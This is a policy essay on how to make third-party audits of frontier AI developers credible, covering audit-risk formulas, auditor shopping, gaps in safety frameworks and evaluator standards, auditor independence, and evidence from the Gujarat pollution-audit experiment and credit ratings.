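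The running example fits this model if inherent risk is 0.60, control risk is 0.50 and detection risk is 0.30. Multiplying the first two gives the 0.30 chance of non-compliance. Multiplying all three gives an audit risk of 0.09, which corresponds to the 90 false clean reports per 1,000 developers.

Auditors can use the formula to plan their work. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* splits detection risk into the risk that broad analytical checks miss an error and the risk that detailed tests then miss it. In its example, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5 percent, sets inherent risk at the maximum of 1.0, and expects controls to fail half the time and analytical checks to miss 30 percent of the remaining errors. The detailed tests may then miss up to 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.50 × 0.30), or 33 percent, of the errors still left.

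An audit risk of 0.09 is the chance that a developer is non-compliant and also gets a clean report. An authority could easily misread it as the share of clean reports that are wrong, which is 90 out of 755, or 12 percent. Leslie (1984) showed in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* that the gap between the two figures widens quickly as the client gets riskier. With a prior chance of material error of 0.05, the multiplied figure is 0.0015 and the true risk after a clean audit is 0.0016. With a prior of 0.75 they are 0.0225 and 0.083, and with 0.95 they are 0.0285 and 0.36. The multiplied figure therefore understates the risk most for the developers that an authority has most reason to doubt.

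### Why nobody can fill in the terms yet

Regulators lack the data to estimate each term for frontier AI. Estimating inherent risk would require a record of how often comparable companies break such commitments when nothing stops them, but there are only a handful of such companies, and their models and practices change within months. Estimating control risk would require tests of the same controls over time, but the first mandatory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028.

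Detection risk is even harder to estimate because it depends heavily on what counts as a breach. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who tests 60 items and finds no deviations may conclude that the true rate is probably below a tolerable 5 percent. For a developer with 4,000 exports of model weights, 5 percent would be 200 unapproved exports. If the only breach was one export of the full model, a random sample of 60 exports would miss it 98.5 percent of the time. An auditor who checked the largest files first might find it immediately if the log was complete. Nobody can say where a real audit would fall between those extremes until auditors test their methods on developers with known breaches.

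The formula also leaves out the most worrying kind of error, mistakes unrelated to sampling, such as misreading the evidence. *AS 2315* treats this risk as negligible because audit firms have quality controls. Frontier AI auditing has no settled system of quality controls, and Brundage and colleagues list high quality standards among the urgent goals not yet met. Auditors who multiply separately estimated risks also assume that the failures are unrelated. But an employee who bypasses the approval system may leave no log entry for the auditor to find, in which case both the control and the audit fail.

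The PCAOB does not present the model as a complete mathematical formula, but a regulator can still use it to calculate how accurate auditors would need to be. To raise its estimate of the probability that a developer complies from 0.70 to 0.95, the regulator would need auditors who wrongly pass no more than about 12 percent of violators. If developers could try three auditors without disclosing failures, each auditor's rate would have to be about 4 percent. The regulator could then ask whether there is evidence that auditors are that accurate.

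### What economists' models of shopping add

The three-tries example assumes that auditors are honest and the developer picks among them blindly. Economists have studied the effects of more realistic motives, mostly in credit ratings, where the seller of an investment pays the agency that rates it.

Published ratings can be biased even when every rater is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that each agency gives an unbiased forecast but that sellers can shop for ratings, and they identify growing complexity as the trigger for inflated ratings. Agencies agree about simple assets, so the seller gains little by shopping, but their honest errors vary more when an asset is complex, and the seller publishes the most favorable rating. For example, if three unbiased scores each have a typical error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 8 points too high. This seems to apply directly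 to frontier AI, where the subject is complex and competent auditors could easily disagree.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) drops the assumption that rating agencies are honest. In its model, an agency gets a private and imperfect signal about an investment and proposes a rating, and the seller pays only if it decides to publish that rating. Some investors understand the conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. The agency inflates a rating when the fee exceeds the value of the future business it expects to lose if caught, so inflation is more likely when more investors are trusting. For a broad range of values, two competing agencies serve the market worse than a monopoly because sellers have more opportunity to shop for a good rating.

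The model predicts more inflation for important clients, and each frontier developer would be a valuable client because there are so few. A law that obliged the authority to accept any clean report would put it in the same position as the model's trusting investors, who take ratings at face value. The penalty to reputation may also be weaker than in finance, because a default exposes an inflated rating, while the theft of an AI model may never be discovered.

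Illinois already prohibits audit fees that depend on the result. This resembles a remedy Bolton and colleagues examine, in which sellers pay before they learn the rating. In their model, paying upfront removes the rating agency's reason to inflate ratings but doesn't stop sellers from shopping for a better one, so they add mandatory disclosure of every rating produced. They also warn that guaranteed fees may weaken the incentive to do careful work, which would make oversight of methods more important. Because Illinois requires developers to publish a summary, a finished report should be hard to hide, but a developer might still end an engagement before the auditor signs.

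Disclosure would also miss a developer that knows in advance which auditor is lenient and hires only that one. Lerner and Tirole (2006) study this choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping*. In their model, the owner of a product or idea picks a certifier, and users decide whether to adopt after hearing the certifier's opinion. A tougher certifier is less likely to approve, but its approval persuades more people. The owner prefers the friendliest certifier that users will still follow, and owners with more attractive products can use friendlier certifiers.

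The licensing authority's own threshold would then determine how lenient an auditor each developer hires. Suppose the authority knows each auditor's error rates and licenses any developer whose chance of compliance it puts at 0.85 or higher. A developer that starts at 0.70 needs an auditor who passes no more than 39 percent of violators, while one that starts at 0.80 can use an auditor who passes 67 percent. Reputable developers would thus tend to get the weakest audits. Lerner and Tirole also find that regulating the choice of certifier often fails to improve on private choices and can make things worse. That conclusion is much less convincing for frontier AI, because users in their model decide for themselves whether to adopt, while the people whom a stolen AI model might harm have no such choice.

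A lenient auditor's approval is even weaker evidence when developers can hide failed audits. According to Bolton and colleagues, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole find that sellers may try the strictest certifier first if nobody can see that they failed. A clean report from a lenient auditor could then mean that a strict one had already turned the developer down.

### Why an unfavorable report can be stronger evidence

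In the running example, auditors fail 70 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant developers, so a clean report multiplies the odds of compliance by 3.2 and an unfavorable one divides them by 14. As long as both error rates are below one half, an unfavorable report is stronger evidence than a clean one whenever auditors wrongly pass violators more often than they wrongly fail compliant developers. This imbalance seems likely when the developer chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor also needs only one well-documented breach to justify an unfavorable report, whereas a clean report depends on the auditor not having missed any breaches.

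Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, show how this depends on the reviewer's toughness. They vary how readily the reviewer passes any product while holding its expertise fixed, where expertise is the gap between the pass rates of good and bad products. The table applies their formulas to auditors with the running example's gap of 0.65 and a developer for which the regulator's starting estimate is 0.70.

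| Auditor | Passes if compliant | Passes if not | Estimate after a clean report | Estimate after an unfavorable report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softest | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Running example | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Tougher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Toughest | 0.65 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

An audit proves whether a firm complies if the softest auditor fails it or the toughest passes it. In Gill and Sgroi's model, a firm always picks one of these two auditors, but only because it can adjust its price after the verdict. A developer seeking a license has no price to adjust, so it will probably choose the friendliest acceptable auditor, as Lerner and Tirole predict.

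An authority should not treat every unfavorable report as decisive. If vague criteria led auditors to fail 30 percent of compliant developers, an unfavorable report would lower the estimate only to 0.50. A reported breach might also matter little for safety, which is a reason to read the auditor's findings before refusing a license.

A missing report can also be evidence. In the model of Bolton and colleagues, sophisticated investors may treat an unpublished rating as a bad one, while trusting investors keep their original estimate. A regulator can treat a missing report as a bad one only if every developer must submit a report by a fixed date. Otherwise, it may just mean that nobody has commissioned an audit.

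## The standards against which a developer is audited

Even a perfect audit shows an authority only whether the developer met the audit criteria. Under the AICPA's test of suitability, those criteria must be relevant to the subject, free from bias, measurable with reasonably consistent results, and complete enough to include anything likely to change a user's decision. Most of the documents available for frontier AI fall short on at least one of these requirements. Developers' own safety frameworks, which Illinois auditors will mainly use, are weakest on completeness.

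### Two frameworks, two clean reports

Imagine two developers, Alder and Birch, that have published these rules for themselves.

| Subject | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of model weights | Two named people approve each one | Any engineering manager may approve one |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Every month, starting before internal use | Once, before public release |
| After an alarming result | Work stops until the board approves new safeguards | Senior staff discuss the result within 30 days |
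| Outside testers | Two groups for each model | None |

An auditor examines a year of records at two companies and finds that both kept every promise. Both get a clean report with the same wording, although one of them, Birch, could have kept its promises and still released a model after an alarming result, as long as senior staff had met to discuss it.

If Alder skips one of its twelve monthly tests, its auditor may well report a material deviation, while Birch keeps its clean report. An authority that compared only the auditors' conclusions would prefer Birch, which ran one test, to Alder, which ran eleven. The easiest way for Alder to avoid another such report would be to promise only quarterly tests next year.

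Whether Birch's framework is complete enough to pass the accountants' test depends on the claim being audited. Its rules are relevant and easy to measure, but Birch wrote them for its own convenience, and most users would want to know that no outsider ever tests its models. The framework is plainly incomplete as a basis for judging the claim "we manage catastrophic risk well." It is complete almost by definition for the narrower claim "we followed our published framework," which is much closer to what the Illinois audit covers. The test is therefore better at screening out vague frameworks than lax ones.

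The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) defends the Illinois approach as a modest start, on the grounds that experts still disagree about safety benchmarks. It also urges other states to set substantive standards for an adequate framework. An auditor would need standards of that kind to fail Birch.

### Wording an auditor can test

Real frameworks often mix promises an auditor can test with promises that nobody could break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores frameworks item by item, quotes one developer's commitment to "work with third parties to evaluate safeguards" only "if we deem that a deployment warrants" such testing and "if high quality third-party testing is available."

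An auditor could check part of this. If the company decided that a release warranted outside testing, the auditor should find a contract and a tester's report. The auditor could also ask whether anyone considered outside testing for each release. But the auditor could not fault a decision that testing was unwarranted, because the framework sets no standard for that decision. A company that never found testing warranted would comply fully. The framework scored 25 percent on replication of evaluations by third parties.

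The same developer commits to publishing evaluation results when it deploys a model. An auditor can easily check this against a list of deployed models, but a single uninformative paragraph might satisfy the commitment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting what an evaluation tests, how the evaluators ran it and how the results affected decisions. So far, the standard covers only chemical and biological risks. An auditor who used STREAM as a criterion could find that a published report left something out.

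NYU Stern cites "we may also solicit external expert input" as another example of untestable wording. The word "may" lets the company choose whether to seek that input, so no evidence could show a breach. A developer could easily fix this by promising to hire outside testers for every model above a stated threshold and to record who approved any exception and why. It could still make exceptions, and the auditor would have records to inspect.

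### Rules for the developer and rules for the auditor

Financial audits depend on two sets of rules. Accounting standards govern the company, including when it may count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards govern the auditor's independence, planning, evidence and reporting. Without accounting standards, even the most careful auditor could confirm only that a company had followed its own bookkeeping methods. Auditors of frontier AI developers are in roughly that position today, because developers largely lack an equivalent of accounting standards.

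The Illinois phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" concerns only the auditor's work. Much of what accountants normally call by that name, such as the material on inventory or unpaid invoices, is irrelevant here. The AICPA's attestation standards and the IAASB's ISAE 3000 would fit much better. An accountant who followed either would have to plan the work, gather enough evidence and document it. Neither contains a method for judging whether a model's safeguards would withstand a determined attacker.

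These texts also bind accountants, but many of the people best able to test frontier models work for nonprofit evaluators, which would have to adopt the accountants' rules voluntarily. Such an evaluator might instead rely on the words "best practices" and follow a text written by evaluators. Two auditors could then follow very different rules and both plausibly satisfy the Act.

If part of the developer's framework is vague, an accountant could normally leave that part out of the report, but the Illinois General Assembly requires a description of whether the developer substantially complied with the whole section. The auditor would have to either leave a gap in the conclusion or decide for themselves what the vague promise means. Interpreting the promise would make the report look more complete, but another auditor might interpret it differently.

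The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate. This seems worthwhile and fairly quick to do. The agency could name the auditing text it means, state the level of assurance it expects, and explain how auditors should treat promises they cannot test.

### AEF-1 and other rules for evaluators

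The most developed rules written specifically for outside AI evaluators are in AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published it on December 4, 2025. Transluce, the nonprofit that founded and chairs the Forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist. The text covers independence, access and transparency, and staff of METR, another nonprofit evaluator, contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own work, as accountants did for a long time.

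AEF-1 is fairly easy to apply because much of it consists of factual questions. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The checklist covers whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors."

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that such questions are too narrow. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer "no" to the employment question. Bak-Coleman reports that when METR assessed Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The control condition would still let a competitor control the evaluator, although AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's equity stake. No specific checklist question covers shares held by an evaluator's sister, or the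 fear of losing access to the next model after a harsh report.

Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months, and the Forum could copy that rule. Dependence on future access is harder to fix, because disclosure can't remove it.

A larger limitation is that AEF-1 governs the terms on which an evaluator works, so an evaluator could meet every condition and still use a test too easy to reveal a dangerous capability. AEF-1 also contains no rules for developers, so an auditor could not use it to fail Birch. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites early adoption of AEF-1 but acknowledges that "far more work will be necessary."

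Governments have begun to write their own guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, addresses third-party evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. The network's members have not yet settled some basic questions. The UK AI Security Institute points to a Canadian paper on what evaluators should share and a French one on what they should prioritize when resources are short.

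The EU's AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators' qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organizations in July 2026. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, notes that its views may still change. Scores would let an authority tell a barely acceptable evaluator from a strong one, which a yes-or-no checklist cannot do.

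### ISO certificates and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 come closer than anything else to the two-part structure of financial auditing. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organization, in 2023. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and impacts, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against 42001, including how competent their auditors must be.

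ISO/IEC 42001 is limited by how general it is. It applies to any organization that develops, provides or uses AI, so the same text has to suit a hospital and a frontier developer. It requires an orderly process for handling risk but lets each organization decide how much risk to accept. Birch could probably get certified if it documented its weak rules and followed them consistently. Other general standards have the same limitation. The AI Standards Hub describes an ISO/IEC specification on evaluating AI quality that "does not state exact metrics and thresholds," because these vary from system to system.

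AIUC-1 involves more technical testing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created it for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. According to Desai, the AICPA and AIUC now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2 examinations of a company's security controls. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter, which suits a frequently changing product better than an annual report does.

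A business buying a customer-service agent needs to know whether the agent leaks data or makes things up. A licensing authority needs to know what the developer does with a model before it goes on sale, including how the developer tests it and who can stop the work. An agent could pass every quarterly test even if the developer of the underlying model broke its own safety framework.

### Industry practice, the EU code and the White House standards

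The Frontier Model Forum gives examples of how outsiders can check a developer's evaluations. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise measures offensive ability or only puzzle-solving, and rerun tests in which the developer's model scored just below a threshold.

These practices would make poor audit criteria as written. The Forum describes them as current practice rather than prescribed standards, and it excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance from its scope. It also recommends assessments "where appropriate," which no auditor could enforce. Its members are the developers themselves, so a legislature that adopted its text would legally require the companies to do what they were already doing in 2025.

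In its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST, the US standards agency, for separate guidance on testing advanced general-purpose AI. NIST's outline starts with definitions and a framework for choosing a testing approach. These would help auditors write comparable reports but would not establish how safe a model must be.

The EU Code of Practice has the best existing criteria for developers, because it covers all of a company's risk management and companies did not write it for themselves. An outline of a safety and security framework by METR (2025), which refers to the code, includes headings for mitigations, qualified evaluation teams, external assessors, reports on each model and "promotion of a healthy risk culture." An auditor could easily check whether a company had filed a report on each model, but two competent auditors might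 disagree about whether its risk culture was healthy. The company still defines the level of risk it will accept, which leaves part of the Birch problem unsolved, although the AI Office can challenge that level.

The minimum standards due under the White House accord by January 31, 2027, could matter more in the United States. The auditors of all six companies will have the same measurable criteria if the standards require two approvals for every export of weights and a log kept for three years, but they will gain almost nothing if the standards require only "appropriate access controls."

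| Document | Author | What it governs | Main gap as an audit standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The developer's conduct | No minimum level; often vague |
| AEF-1 | AI Evaluator Forum | The terms of an outside evaluation | No rules for developers; narrow conflict questions |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | AI management in any organization | No limits on dangerous capabilities |
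| ISO/IEC 42006 | ISO and IEC | Bodies that certify against 42001 | Inherits the limits of 42001 |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | AI agents | Not designed for developers that train frontier models |
| Third-party assessment practices | Frontier Model Forum | Checks on evaluations and safeguards | Describes practice without requiring it |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts convened by the EU | Management of systemic risk | The company defines acceptable risk |
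| White House minimum standards | Unspecified | Internal controls | No text as of early December 2026 |

### Whether to write standards now

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the Illinois audit as premature, because there were no certified auditors, established methods or accepted safety standards. The Chamber of Progress called the requirement "all liability and no standards," according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The complaint has some force, since a developer cannot know in advance what an auditor will treat as a material deviation. But postponing audits would remove the main reason to develop methods. NYU Stern replies that the 2028 start leaves enough time and that the law will encourage the development of standards. This is plausible for audit methods,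 since the Act requires auditors to describe their methodology in the report and developers to publish a redacted copy.

People who support audits worry instead that standards written now would preserve weak practice. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise" or fall behind the industry. Once a law names a test, developers have a reason to prepare for that test and little reason to do more. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly built assessment system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than people. A weak official standard would protect Birch in this way, because the company could answer any criticism by pointing to its certificate.

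Without shared standards, nobody can compare audit reports. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites field scans which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. Suppose 2 percent of a developer's 4,000 exports lacked approval. An auditor who checked 10 exports at random would have an 82 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, compared with about 2 percent for an auditor who checked 200. If neither had to follow a rule on sample size or disclose the number, their clean reports could look identical.

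Governments could adopt rules on sample sizes, record-keeping and conflicts of interest now, because these rules do not depend much on what the newest model can do. The same goes for simple duties on developers, such as logging every export and finishing tests before release. The case for waiting is strong for capability thresholds and required safeguards, which will age faster. A legislature could leave those to an agency and give each version an expiry date, so that an outdated rule lapses unless someone renews it.

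A separate difficulty is that Brundage and colleagues want to protect audit criteria against gaming, while accountants insist that users be able to see the criteria. Schools handle a similar conflict by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam questions secret. An audit standard could likewise state which capability the auditor must test for, and how thoroughly, without revealing the test items.

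### Thresholds, safeguards and materiality

Even a numerical threshold may not settle whether a developer has crossed it, as a recent case shows. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was accelerating its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below two but adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

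METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. On a related measure, progress on an index of benchmarks, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

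Better access would not fully solve this, because the answer depends on the choice of method. A standard could specify the data, the baseline period and the calculation in advance. It could also require a developer to act whenever the confidence interval includes the threshold. If Anthropic's threshold were a doubling on that index, it would have to act, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2. Auditors could apply such a rule consistently, though the index might be a poor measure of the danger.

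Setting a standard for whether safeguards are sufficient is harder still. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so a single successful test proves little. Suppose a safeguard fails once in every 1,000 attempts, independently each time. Testers who made 500 attempts would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no failure, while an attacker who made 5,000 would have a 99 percent chance of getting through. A standard can specify the number of attempts and the testers' skill. But to specify a tolerable failure rate, its writers would have to decide how much harm is acceptable, which is more a political judgment than a technical one.

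Financial auditors often start judging materiality from a rule of thumb such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit, but deviations from a safety framework, such as a late test or a missing signature, have no common unit. Small numerical differences can also matter more. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would be trivial in most accounts but could determine whether stronger safeguards apply under a safety framework, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two." A workable standard might list deviations that auditors must always treat as material, such as an unapproved export of a full model, a release before the required tests, or a result reported as below a threshold when the margin of error includes the threshold.

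## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A competent, principled auditor may still hesitate to sign an unfavorable report, because the company it would criticize is usually its customer. Developers can also influence auditors in ways other than paying them, and a rule that blocks one kind of influence often leaves the others open.

### Seven channels of influence

The table sets seven channels against the rules in Illinois and in the New York bill of May 2026.

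| Channel | How a developer could use it | Rules that address it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Hire the auditor it expects to be lenient | Illinois requires competence; the New York bill would require accreditation from 2029 | The developer still chooses |
| Fee | Pay more for a clean report, or too little for thorough work | Illinois bans fees that depend on the result | No minimum fee or amount of work |
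| Renewal | Replace an auditor after a harsh report | None in Illinois | The developer may switch every year |
| Other services | Offer the auditor consulting work | Illinois requires disclosure of conflicts | No clear ban on consulting |
| Equity | Let the auditor share in its growth | Illinois bans financial interests between auditor and developer | Less clear for subcontractors and relatives |
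| Staff moves | Hire the people who audit it | The New York bill would allow a temporary bar on such jobs | No waiting period in Illinois |
| Future access | Favor friendly evaluators when the next model is ready | Illinois gives auditors a right to materials for the audit itself | Other early access stays voluntary |

Developers often choose the terms of an audit as well as the firm. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of frontier AI are done under individually negotiated contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. They recommend standard contract terms, which would make it harder for developers to shop for an auditor willing to accept a narrow scope.

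Conflicts of interest from equity are hard to avoid because many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them and still own shares. Several of these companies are private, so former employees may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit, but would let other team members hold them if they disclosed it. Under that rule, an engineer on the team with $3 million of unsold shares could test the developer's safeguards. Disclosure would help the licensing authority discount the engineer's findings, but the engineer would still lose money if the report hurt the company.

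Brundage and colleagues propose a similar compromise for people who have recently left a developer. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. The risk is that a nominally independent lead auditor signs whatever the subcontractor writes. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings personally, as Illinois does.

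### Why a flat fee is not enough

Suppose an audit firm earns $2 million whatever it concludes. It expects to make $5 million in profit from future work if it keeps the developer as a client, and it believes an unfavorable report would cut the chance of that from 90 to 50 percent. The unfavorable report would cost the firm 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million, in expected profit. A $2 million bonus for a clean report, which Illinois would prohibit, would create the same incentive. The developer doesn't have to make a threat, since the auditor knows it can be replaced.

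A fixed term would weaken this incentive. If the developer had to keep the same auditor for five years and could not reappoint it afterward, the auditor would not lose the contract over a harsh report in the second year. The auditor might still worry about its reputation with other developers, and there are few of them to work for.

The prospect of access to future models can influence even evaluators who charge nothing. An evaluator that studies dangerous capabilities needs to see new models early, and in most places the developer decides who sees them. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may put implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings or disclosures that could jeopardize their access. For a research group, losing early access to the next model could be worse than losing a paying client. A ban on result-dependent fees does not address this pressure on evaluators that take no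 fee.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a regulator changes auditors' incentives comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit annual audits by outside firms. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state's pollution control board.

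Plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At such low prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. The board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

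Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's cooperation. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to be audited by private firms. They randomly placed 233 plants in the reformed system and left 240 under the old rules for two years, 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

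- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool instead of a fee from the plant. This was enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. These were back-checks, independent second inspections of a sample of the auditor's work.
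- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges visit plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. They could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

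| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Average fee per audit, in rupees | 24,000 | 45,000 |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75 to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, while 59 percent of back-checks found levels above it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent across all pollutants. A remaining cluster of readings just under the limit suggests that some false reporting continued.

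These figures give a rough estimate of the share of violators that auditors pass, which is the number that matters most to a licensing authority. Back-checks under the old system found 44 percent of readings over the limit, and auditors passed about 65 percent of those. Under the reformed system, they passed about 14 percent of the readings over the limit. If an authority initially put the probability of compliance at 0.70, and auditors never failed a compliant reading, a clean result would raise that probability to 0.78 under the old system and 0.94 under the new one.

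Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other group about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The estimate is somewhat fragile. It falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

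The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of the cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of those where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits of AI developers might likewise change little in Illinois, where an unfavorable report has no automatic consequence.

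### What the experiment could not separate

The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so an authority cannot learn from it which ones to copy. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors might keep the higher pay without improving their audits. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants still rewarded a reputation for leniency, and random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the work.

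When accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the reformed system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, but the researchers did not randomize when they began. Some audit firms also worked with both groups of plants at the same time and reported more pollution at those under the reformed system, so better auditors joining that system cannot explain the whole result.

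The three-year limit on repeat audits applied to both groups, but auditors under the old system still passed most violators. Mandatory rotation therefore probably does little when the client picks the replacement.

Gujarat adopted only some of the reforms. The state introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015 but had still not introduced on-site back-checks in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by 3ie, which helped fund the study. Officials reviewed the paperwork themselves. Without back-checks, the board lacked the measurements needed to tell whether auditors had resumed false reporting.

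### How frontier AI differs

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. The White House accord covers six developers, but only a handful of organizations specialize in evaluating frontier models. If a regulator had four qualified auditors and had to exclude two because of conflicts of interest, random assignment would choose between the remaining two, and the developer could easily prepare for either.

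Pollution is also easier to measure again than the adequacy of an AI developer's safeguards, because a second team can sample the same pipe with the same equipment. A second team could check a developer's export logs in much the same way. This would not work for judging whether safeguards are adequate, because competent auditors may honestly disagree. Better incentives help most when auditors know the truth and conceal it, but in frontier AI they may often not know it.

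Duflo and colleagues suggest that where getting to know a client is costly, as in financial auditing, assignments should probably last longer than a year. AI auditing is similar, since an auditor has to spend weeks learning a developer's systems. They also suggest that auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, but given recent American experience, they doubt that reputation is enough without oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

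Low prices could be as much of a problem in AI as they were in Gujarat. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that the White House accord needs rules, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has a commercial interest in such rules, but Gujarat's audit prices support the argument.

### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies have worked under both payment systems, so researchers can use them to study payment separately from the rest of the Gujarat package. Investors once paid for ratings of corporate bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

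In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds from 1971 to 1978. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than those of Moody's, which already charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern fits a conflict of interest well. A general improvement in the bonds would have raised Moody's ratings too, so it can't explain why the difference disappeared. The effect was modest, with an average rise of a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points.

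More recent evidence is less favorable to changing who pays. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Neither payment model produced consistently stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate, so differences between agencies can evidently matter more than who pays them.

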